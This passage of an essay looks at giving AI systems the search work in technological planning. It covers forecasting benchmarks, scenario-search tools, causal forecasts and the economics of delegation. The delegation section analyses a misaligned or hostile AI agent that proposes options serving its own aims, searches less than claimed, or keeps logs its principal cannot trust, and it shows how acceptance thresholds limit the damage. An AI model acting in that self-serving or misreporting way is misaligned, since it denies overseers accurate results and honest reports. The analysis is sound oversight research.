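Economists have proposed a more modest role for machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models innovation as a search through combinations, such as the molecules that might make a drug. If a molecule can include or omit each of 30 components, there are about a billion possible molecules. A laboratory can test only a few, so the order of testing matters.

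In their model, an AI system or a human expert gives each candidate a probability of success. The laboratory ranks the candidates and tests them from the top. It stops at the first success, or when the next candidate is too unlikely to work to be worth the cost of a test. This is Weitzman's rule for opening boxes in the special case where every box has the same prize and the same fee. If q₁ is the top candidate's probability of success, q₂ the next one's, and so on, the chance of at least one success in n tests is

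P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 compounds, ten of which work, and can afford five tests.

| Ranking | Chance that each of the first five works | Chance of a success | Average number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 5% | 4.9 |
| Weak | 5%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 2% | 15% | 4.6 |
| Strong | 20%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 45% | 3.7 |

Success is nine times as likely with the strong ranking as with no ranking, and the search takes fewer tests on average. The strong ranking can also make a search worthwhile. If a test costs 4% of what a success is worth, a laboratory with no ranking should not test anything, while one with the strong ranking should be willing to run all five tests.

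Machines have already made useful predictions. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) describes how AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, helped one biologist find in half an hour a structure that had puzzled his laboratory for a decade.

The model makes some favourable assumptions. The list of combinations is fixed, so the machine does not have to invent a new kind of component. A candidate that passes the test always works. The laboratory also assumes that the predicted probabilities are correct. If the strong ranking were overconfident and the true probabilities were those of the weak one, the chance of a success would be 15%, not 45%.

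Testing can also become the bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity. One possible remedy is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes a candidate, a robot tests it, and the system uses the result to choose the next candidate. Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests are most valuable when a laboratory runs them one after another, because it can stop as soon as one succeeds.

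No comparable laboratory exists for a country's energy system. Ranking can therefore help a ministry decide which battery materials to test, but it helps much less in deciding whether the whole grid should depend on batteries.

### Keeping up with fast progress in AI

A more recent argument is that people will need machines to plan for a world that machines are changing. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) discuss existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They argue that people handle new problems better when they see them coming, and that AI forecasting tools could help people foresee them. AI could also make some kinds of planning practical that now take too much labour. For example, a system could check how each new piece of information affects everything in an organisation's database, then identify where the organisation's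 strategy might need a serious rethink.

Companies will probably build many of these tools anyway, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that the less profitable ones could arrive months or even years later than necessary. When AI is advancing quickly, a short delay could let a dangerous capability appear before the tool that would have helped people prepare for it. They therefore want more people to work on the useful tools now. People can often do this without anyone else's agreement, while delaying a dangerous technology is more likely to require a consensus.

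Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describe what some of these tools might look like. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that AI progress may become too fast for people to keep up with, and that nobody has a clear view of the main branch points ahead. Expert scenario planning is slow and expensive, so Forethought proposes an automated simulator that would work as follows:

1. The user describes a situation and a possible action. The system asks about missing details, and the user can fix each one or leave it to vary.
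2. The system identifies the main actors and forces, and does background research on them where necessary.
3. It moves the situation forward in time. AI systems make decisions for the actors, like players in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system judges the effects of those decisions and of outside forces.
4. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times.
5. An automated research process looks for patterns across all the runs.
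6. The user receives a summary of likely outcomes and turning points, and can ask what would happen under a different action.

Suppose an energy ministry simulates a new reactor programme 400 times. A key supplier closes in 100 of the runs, and the programme fails in 80 of those (80%). It also fails in 80 of the other 300 (27%). The difference suggests that the supplier's closure is a branch point, and the ministry could look for a second supplier before it commits any money.

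But those percentages describe the simulated world. If the game master consistently overestimated how often suppliers close, more runs would make the percentages more precise without correcting the error. Forethought acknowledges that such a bias would affect everything that follows from the game master's judgements.

Forethought also admits that nobody can check scenarios about 2030 until 2030. It suggests partial checks, such as comparing the scenarios with expert judgement or testing the simulator on historical situations. For a historical test, developers could use an AI model trained only on material from before the events, so that the outcome was not in its training data. But a simulator that did well on the past could still fail on a future that AI had changed. If AI changes the world faster, planners may need such a tool more, but its past record will be weaker evidence of whether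 they can trust it.

Forethought believes even an unvalidated simulator could be useful because it would make people consider more possibilities. That is a reasonable case for using it to look for branch points the ministry has missed. Officials can investigate the supplier's finances themselves once the simulation has alerted them to the risk. The case for relying on the simulator's probabilities is much weaker, and Forethought warns that too much trust in such tools could lead to bad decisions.

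### The general argument

These arguments have different aims, but they suggest a general case for handing over the search:

1. Planners would make better technological choices if they examined more options and more possible futures. (Empirical)
2. Machines can examine many more of these than people can in the time available. (Empirical)
3. The models that machines search are accurate enough that options which do well in them also tend to do well in reality. (Empirical)
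4. People can give the machine a criterion that captures what they want. (Empirical, although what they ought to want is a question of values)
5. People can check the results well enough to catch serious errors before acting on them. (Empirical)
6. The likely improvement in decisions is worth the cost and the risks of relying on a machine. (Partly empirical and partly a value judgement)
7. Planners should use a method whose benefits are worth its costs and risks. (A value judgement)
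8. Therefore, planners should hand at least part of the search to machines. (The conclusion)

The argument can succeed for one decision and fail for another. A chemist with a ranked list of compounds can test premises 3 and 5 in the laboratory within months. A government choosing a power source for 2060 can test parts of its model, such as how the grid would handle a calm winter night, but it must commit long before it can learn whether the model was right about the people who will use the power.

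## How well do machines search possible futures today?

The case for handing the search to machines depends on how accurate they are. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for forecasts of single events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. They know less about how well machines can work out what a choice would cause, or write whole scenarios.

### Scoring a forecast

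Researchers usually score a forecast on a yes-or-no question with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because if an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, while one who exaggerates to 90% will score 0.25.

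Few people understand squared probabilities intuitively, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) proposes the Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. An average Brier score of 0.09 gives 70.

ForecastBench, an ongoing competition between AI systems and people, uses this index. Its questions are about future events, so a system can't have seen the answers in its training data. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from published figures such as share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

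### The parity dispute

In July 2026 several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had ForecastBench scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system scored highest and was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

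"Indistinguishable" here is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure is about 15%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and today's systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare the two groups, but it warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

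This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. *Not So Fast* compares the result to a race in which one side left the track two years ago. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are little different from dataset questions.

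The age of the human forecasts may matter less than the objection suggests, since people have no obvious reason to have become much better at forecasting in two years, except by using AI. The comparison also uses the median of the group's forecasts, which gives the superforecasters some of the advantage of a team. A bigger problem is that the two sides answered different questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Alexander (2026) was still citing the July result when he reviewed the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November.

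The questions are also short-term compared with most technological choices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says they range from a week to ten years ahead. But the human forecasts date from July 2024, so nobody can yet compare people and machines on questions more than about two and a half years ahead.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

Each market question includes the market's current price, which is roughly the probability that traders give the event, so a system could do well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

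In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a clear lead over it, and neither lead was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus estimates that luck alone would produce about two such leads. He adds that it is also fair to judge these two without the correction, because others had singled them out before he ran his tests. By that standard, both beat the market.

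Dominus's calculation compares the 442 entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, although he describes them as losing to the price they were shown. The price on the due date was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so the test is harder than he suggests. A separate comparison with the older price had a similar result, with 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard doing no better than a forecaster who copied that price. The table shows the index for market questions in August 2026.

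| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' figure was 80.3 in April and later fell, even though their forecasts had not changed, because the index also depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is.

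The first row may worry a planner most, because few technological choices have a market price, and without one the baseline models did hardly better than someone who always says 50%. Those models lacked the search tools that the top systems use, so a system like Cassi's could probably do better on a question no market covers. Dominus found no published test of outside systems with and without the price.

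The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment stresses that superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting. They put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters were better. When an event happens, a 92% forecast has a squared error of 0.006 and a 100% forecast has an error of 0, so one such success hardly separates them.

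### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots (automated forecasters). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that round by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

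| Tournament | Professionals' lead, in points a question | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | not given |

The intervals for the first five rounds come from Metaculus. Most of the change happened between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The spring round had 297 scored questions, and its interval is narrow enough to rule out a lead as large as those in early 2025.

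The best individual people were still ahead in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a planner who averaged every available system would get much worse forecasts than one who knew which to trust.

The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with about 50 questions a season, gives a similar impression. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July post that prompted the parity report, called this a statistical dead heat. By 20 August, a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins.

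Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't match the best people, has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he attributes much of their success to the amount of work they can do. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week. One read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. He works with Preseen, so he has a conflict of interest, though he was sceptical before.

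### Asking what a choice would cause

De Neufville also observes that a decision-maker can't tell what to do from the probability of one outcome alone. An energy ministry deciding whether to fund a reactor programme wants to know how its choice would change the chance of high electricity prices. It could ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of high prices both if the ministry funds the programme and if it doesn't. But even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast could lead the ministry to the wrong choice.

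Suppose there is a 50% chance of a gas shortage. A shortage would raise prices and push the ministry towards nuclear power, so the ministry would fund the nuclear programme 80% of the time in a shortage and 20% of the time otherwise. The programme lowers the chance of high prices by ten percentage points whether or not there is a shortage.

| Chance of high prices | If the ministry funds the programme | If it does not |
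| --- | --- | --- |
| With a gas shortage | 60% | 70% |
| Without a gas shortage | 10% | 20% |
| Conditional forecast | 50% | 30% |
| Causal forecast | 35% | 45% |

The conditional forecast makes the programme look harmful because it is higher when the programme is funded. News of funding is a sign that a shortage has probably occurred, so the forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. A causal forecast estimates what would happen if the ministry funded the programme whether or not there was a shortage. It therefore uses the original 50% chance of a shortage, which gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. The two kinds of forecast agree only when nothing that influences the choice also affects the outcome in some other way, as in a randomised trial.

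Alexander makes the same point with elections. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so opposition wins can be followed by bad economies more often even when the opposition's policies do no harm. He notes that prediction markets can't settle causal questions, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice.

The table suggests that a forecaster can build a causal forecast from conditional ones by splitting the question by every factor that affects both the choice and the outcome, forecasting each case, and combining the results. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 cases, which is too many for a team of people, but a machine could forecast them all at a higher computing cost. According to Alexander, at least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method also needs a list of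 the right factors. If nobody had thought of the gas shortage, the machine could have forecast every case for the other factors and still got the sign of the effect wrong.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They would not guess whether it was ahead of an average intelligent person, and they were preparing a benchmark to find out.

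To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build up rival societies. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times with each version. If a country goes bankrupt in 30 of 100 games with a new tax and 45 of 100 without it, they have a good estimate of the tax's effect and can compare an AI's forecast with it. The institute has not yet published results. Such an experiment can show whether a system confuses the two types of question, but not how well it would do when its information leaves out important factors, because the game's rules contain every factor that matters.

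### Forecasts of AI progress

Anyone planning more than a few years ahead now has to guess how AI will develop, and forecasters have done this badly. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human forecasters and AI systems gave only about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, posted a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

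Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, though one such miss is weak evidence and some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI is a special case. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

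One explanation is that good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and expect gradual change, habits that suit subjects that change more slowly than AI. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises from 1 to 4 in a year. A forecaster who expects the same gain again will predict 7, but if the measure quadruples again, it will reach 16. Nardo adds that the people who did well were willing to project this kind of growth forward even when the result sounded like science fiction. AI forecasters may share human forecasters' caution because they learned from human writing, though nobody seems to have tested this.

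The forecasters may also have misjudged how close the Riemann hypothesis was to being proved. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that a separate proof of a more general version, by people working without AI, appeared on the same day. If people were closer to a proof than almost anyone knew, some of the surprise had little to do with AI.

A third possibility is that forecasters disagree about what to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. At an 80% success rate, lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google found. On this view, a forecaster who seemed too cautious about benchmarks may have been about right on how much practical work AI could do. A proof is closer to a benchmark task than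 to most office work, because the problem is stated precisely and anyone with the right software or training can check the answer.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario they had helped to write. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 when more data came in. At the revised rate, a development the scenario put a year away would take 16 months. An energy ministry estimating data centres’ electricity needs would be wise to consider both a trend line and a slower case, and not to treat the median forecast of either people or machines as safe.

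### Searching whole scenarios

A good forecaster, human or machine, still answers only the questions somebody asks. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe a program that finds the scenarios itself. It works as follows:

1. An analyst lists the facts that describe the situation and the events that can change them. Each event has conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow it.
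2. The analyst states the starting facts and sets a budget, the largest number of events a scenario may contain. There is no goal to reach.
3. The program searches all sequences of events within the budget and rejects those that break its rules. An actor must have a reason for each move, the events must form one connected story, and no two facts may contradict each other. The story must also change something the organisation cares about and end differently from what it expects.
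4. The program returns one scenario for each different outcome.

The analyst defines an outcome by choosing a few facts, called drivers. In a small example modelled on Shell's work before the 1973 oil crisis, the drivers are whether the oil exporters act together and whether there is a war. If a sequence can contain at most three events, 14 sequences are possible, including the empty one. Ten fail because nothing follows from one of their events, for example when a war breaks out and nobody responds. The empty sequence fails because it changes nothing, and another fails because it stops before the war has affected the importing country's ability to buy oil. Two scenarios remain. In one, war breaks out, the importing country resupplies its ally, and the exporters impose an embargo. In the other, the exporters fall out and the importing country's economy grows.

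The first full case covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. The model has 65 kinds of event, such as threats, sanctions and strikes. A script took the state of relations on 1 January 2021 mostly from news reports of the week before. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes in about eight seconds on a laptop.

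The other 32,760 combinations include the starting one, in which everyone is at peace, and those that would take more than five events or break the rules. For a war to start, one side has to mass its forces and then strike, and a threat has to come first if the two countries aren't already hostile. Raising the limit on events allows more outcomes, but a limit of seven still allows only 11.

Five of the 15 pairs go to war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of the five later fought: Russia and Ukraine from 2022, Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States in 2025. Iran and Ukraine did not, and neither did Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight scenarios later went to war.

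Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have included all three that went to war about 2% of the time. But the starting facts already described seven pairs as tense or hostile, including those three, and five picked at random from the seven would have included all three 29% of the time. The search therefore added less than the headline result suggests, and most of the useful information was in the news from the first week.

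The scenarios were also less accurate about how the wars would start. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for help. In the simplest scenario of war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then fired missiles at an American base. A government that wanted to prevent the war would have needed an accurate prediction of how it would come about as well as that it would happen.

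### What the shipping scenarios missed

The second case is about how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. It covers the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, again from 1 January 2021. The drivers are whether the route is closed at the end, whether ships have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. For each route the program found three outcomes, in which the route was closed, ships had diverted, or both.

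For Suez, the set included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed the stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceeds the budget of five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could reach a stoppage, but a budget of seven still produced three outcomes for Suez.

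For Panama, the set included a diversion but gave it the wrong cause and the wrong route. In the scenario, an accident blocks the canal and ships sail round South America. In reality, a drought cut traffic and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by train. The program could not have found that response however long it searched, because the model had no event for moving cargo by rail. For Baltimore, the set correctly included a blocked port and diverted ships, both of which happened after a ship hit a bridge in March 2024. None of the three outcomes for Hormuz occurred before 2026.

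Polyscene shows that an exhaustive search of event sequences is practical if the model and the budget are small enough. Its failures came from these two limits. The budget excluded a longer sequence from the Suez set, and the Panama model lacked an event.

### Can a model written afterwards be a test?

The researchers chose the countries, events and drivers already knowing what had happened between 2021 and 2026. As precautions, they used an existing international list of event types for the conflict case and sources from before 2021 for the shipping events, and they set the thresholds for reading the political news using data from 2020. But they based the threshold for a closed shipping route on the *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, which came after the starting date. They report that event separately and don't count it as a success.

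Hindsight can also enter in less obvious ways. A researcher choosing six countries in January 2021 might have included India and Pakistan, or China and Taiwan, and the program could then have found fewer of the wars that followed. The researchers also decided afterwards that a two-day exchange of strikes counts as a war, although the model's threshold is 280 uses of force by each side in a week. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not as a separate test, which seems right. It shows that the program can produce sensible scenarios from facts available at the time, but it doesn't measure how often the program would be right.

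A real test would fix the model in advance. The researchers could publish scenarios for 2027–2032 now, with the same rules for what counts as a war, and ask a few people to write rival lists of the same length. They could also have a language model trained on no data from after 2020 do the modelling, though they would have to avoid guiding its choices.

IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor also searches sequences of events, but it uses experts' estimates of likelihood to prefer the more probable ones, then groups similar results into scenarios. Polyscene deliberately doesn't rank futures, so a familiar one gets no advantage over a strange one. This helps planners notice neglected possibilities, but a planner who can afford to prepare for only two of the eight outcomes would want to know which are more likely.

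Language models can write scenarios without a hand-built list of events, so they might well have included trains across Panama. Their stories also read better. But Abdelwahed and colleagues cite evidence that such stories often contradict themselves, and a language model can't guarantee that each event was possible when it happened. A language model could generate events and a program like Polyscene could check the sequences, but the quality of the generated events would still need testing.

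Scenarios are hard to score because they rarely come with probabilities. Wen and Gui address this in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* with WorldFork, which turns an event into branching timelines and tracks how much probability lies on each path and how much is still unresolved. A fixed rule then extracts a forecast that researchers can score. They can also trace a bad forecast to the branch where it went wrong, which they couldn't do if the forecast were only a single number.

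## What can go wrong when the searcher has other aims or makes errors?

A ministry that hands over a search usually sees only what the searcher brings back. The searcher, whether a machine, a company or a team of engineers, may have passed over better options that suited it less. It may also have made an honest mistake that makes its proposal look better than it is. Economists have studied the first danger since the 1970s in the theory of delegation, in which a "principal" hands over a task to an "agent".

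### Limits instead of payments

Delegation theory mostly assumes that the principal can't pay the agent for good results and can only decide beforehand what to accept. A regulator is often in this position, since it can approve or refuse a company's plan but can't reward the company for a better one.

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the first model. Suppose a grid needs an investment of anywhere between 0 and 10 billion, with every amount equally likely, and only the grid's operator knows the right figure. The operator always wants to spend 1 billion more than the grid needs. The ministry does better by letting the operator choose any amount up to a cap than by guessing the amount itself. If the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error, the best cap is 9 billion, or 7 billion for an operator that wants 3 billion too much. An agent whose aims are closer to the principal's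 gets more freedom, a pattern economists call the "ally principle". It can fail when the best rule is more complicated than a single range.

Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, changed what the agent knows. In their model the agent has several projects available, and the principal can examine the one the agent picks but never learns what the others were. They began with mergers. Suppose a company could make either of two:

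| Merger | Gain to the company | Gain to consumers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A regulator who wants the highest total might approve any merger with a positive total. The company would propose the first merger. If the regulator approved only mergers that benefit consumers, the company would have to propose the second merger, and the total would be higher. But if only the first merger was available, the stricter rule would block it and lose its total of 6. With these numbers, the stricter rule is better if there is more than a 75% chance that the company has both options.

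Armstrong and Vickers proved that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should refuse some projects that are better than nothing. Refusing a barely worthwhile project loses almost nothing, and it may push the agent towards a much better one. The principal should also demand more from projects that benefit the agent more. Under fairly mild conditions, the rule should become stricter when the agent has more projects to choose from, as a fast machine would. The advice partly reverses if the agent has to work to find projects. The principal may then accept some slightly harmful ones, because an agent who expects to be refused will stop looking.

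### A guarantee that holds whatever the agent wants

To find the best rule, Armstrong and Vickers needed to know how the agent's gains vary from project to project. Few people could provide that information about a machine. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much value a principal can get without it. In their main model, the agent draws n options at random and proposes one. The principal sees what that option is worth to itself and accepts it only if the value is above a threshold it announced in advance.

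They proved that some threshold always gives the principal, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining all n options and taking the best, however different the agent's aims are. If an option's value to the agent is unrelated to its value to the principal and exact ties never occur, the guarantee rises to about 63%.

Suppose the agent examines ten options, each worth between 0 and 1 to the principal, with every value equally likely. A principal who could search alone would find a best option worth 10/11, or 0.91, on average. An agent with unrelated tastes and no threshold would in effect propose an option at random, worth 0.50. With a threshold θ, at least one option passes with probability 1 − θ¹⁰, and the agent's favourite among those that pass is worth (1 + θ)/2 on average. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

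(1 − θ¹⁰) × (1 + θ)/2

This is highest when θ is about 0.73. Nothing passes about 4% of the time, and the payoff is about 0.83.

A hostile agent might always propose the worst option that the principal will accept. The principal's expected payoff is then θ + 1/11 − θ¹⁰ − θ¹¹/11, which still reaches about 0.78 when θ is about 0.77, its best value.

| Who searches | 10 options | 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
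| The principal | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| An agent with unrelated tastes, no threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same agent, best threshold | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| A hostile agent, no threshold | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The same agent, best threshold | 0.78 | 0.95 |

A larger search makes the hostile agent more dangerous if the principal accepts anything, but more useful if the principal sets a good threshold. With 100 options, the principal can set the threshold at about 0.95 and still expect an option to pass.

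### Why half is always possible

The proof draws on an old gambling problem. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. A "prophet inequality" compares the gambler's average winnings with those of a prophet who sees every prize in advance. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable fixed threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

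Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegation has the same structure as the gambler's problem. If the options are lined up from the agent's most preferred to its least, the agent will propose the first one that passes the threshold, which is the one the gambler would take.

To see where the half comes from, set the threshold θ at the median value of the best option, so that the best option beats θ half the time. Half the time, then, the principal accepts something worth at least θ, which contributes ½θ to the average. An option may also be worth more than θ. The principal is certain to receive this excess when no other option passes, because the agent then has nothing else to propose. For any one option, the others all fall short at least half the time, so the principal gets at least half of its average excess. Adding these up gives

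expected payoff ≥ ½ × (θ + the sum of every option's average excess over θ)

The best option can't be worth more than θ plus the sum of all the excesses, so the amount in brackets is at least what the principal would get by searching alone. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the guarantee holds for every agent.

The guarantee is for the worst case. In the ten-option example, the median rule sets θ at 0.93 and yields only about 0.48, because it rejects all ten options half the time. A principal who knows more about the options can usually choose a better threshold.

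No rule can guarantee the principal more than half of what it would get if it could see every option itself. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, proved this for a wider class of problems, and a case with two options shows why. Suppose a safe design is always worth 1, while a risky one has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent prefers the safe design. A principal that could see both would pick the better one and get 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 on average. If the principal accepts both designs, the agent always proposes the safe one, worth 1. If the principal accepts only the risky one, it also gets 1 on average, about half of 1.99.

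Kleinberg and Kleinberg also considered an agent who pays to test options from a known list. The principal's threshold then applies to each option's reservation price, the number used in Weitzman's rule to choose which option to test first. The principal again gets at least half of what the best search would yield, after subtracting the cost of the tests.

### Choosing several projects at once

Governments often choose a set of projects, and whether one project belongs in the set may depend on the others. Bechtel and Dughmi extended the theory to such cases. In their example, a firm uses a recruitment agency to hire a team that must cover certain skills. One constraint limits which candidates the agency can investigate, and another limits which teams the firm can hire. For many kinds of constraint, the firm can still secure a fixed fraction of what it would get by recruiting for itself.

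For one family of constraints, called matroids, that fraction was a quarter when nothing limited the investigation. The simplest matroid is a rule such as "choose at most two". *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raised the fraction to a half, the highest possible for a fixed list of acceptable proposals. Its method sometimes forbids combinations that the original constraint would allow.

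They give an example in which the principal can choose two of three projects. Two are safe and worth 1 each. The third has a one-in-four chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the agent likes it least. If the principal accepts any pair, the agent proposes the two safe projects, worth 2 in total. If the principal accepts at most one safe project, the agent will add the risky one whenever the search shows it is worth 12. The principal then gets 1 + 12/4 = 4 on average, compared with 4.75 if the principal searched without the agent. A research ministry could likewise reserve part of its budget for ambitious projects, so that an agent who preferred routine ones could not spend the whole budget on them.

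### What the principal has to know

The principal needs to know how many options the agent examined. Suppose the ministry sets a threshold of 0.73 because it expects the agent to examine ten options, but the agent examines only three to save effort. There is then a 39% chance that none of them will pass, and the average payoff falls from 0.83 to 0.53. A machine could keep a log of what it examined, but the ministry would need to be able to trust the log.

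The principal also has to know roughly how good the options are likely to be. If they were all worth between 0 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.73 would reject every one. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, point out that with a single agent, no rule that ignores the distribution of the options' values can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. A principal who repeatedly delegates similar tasks can learn the distribution from experience, but for a radically new technology there may be no similar tasks.

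Competition can partly make up for missing knowledge. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work in which several agents each propose an option and only the winner benefits. In some versions the principal's payoff approaches the best possible as the number of agents grows, but the benefit depends heavily on what the agents know and how alike their options are. *ALIGN* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It assumes that each model generates the same number of answers and submits one, and that no model submits an answer when it has another that is better for either the model or the principal and no worse for the other. Without such conditions, a misaligned "super agent" could drive the principal's payoff close to zero. Several copies of one model might also provide little competition, since they would tend to have the same aims and make the same mistakes.

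The theory also assumes that the agent would rather have a proposal accepted than see nothing happen. An agent who benefits from the status quo can propose nothing, and no threshold will prevent that.

The most demanding assumption is that the principal can see what the proposal is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi defend it for cases such as hiring, where the agency can send evidence of a candidate's skills. The assumption is much less plausible for an energy system whose value depends on what happens over the next 40 years.

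### When checking is expensive or impossible

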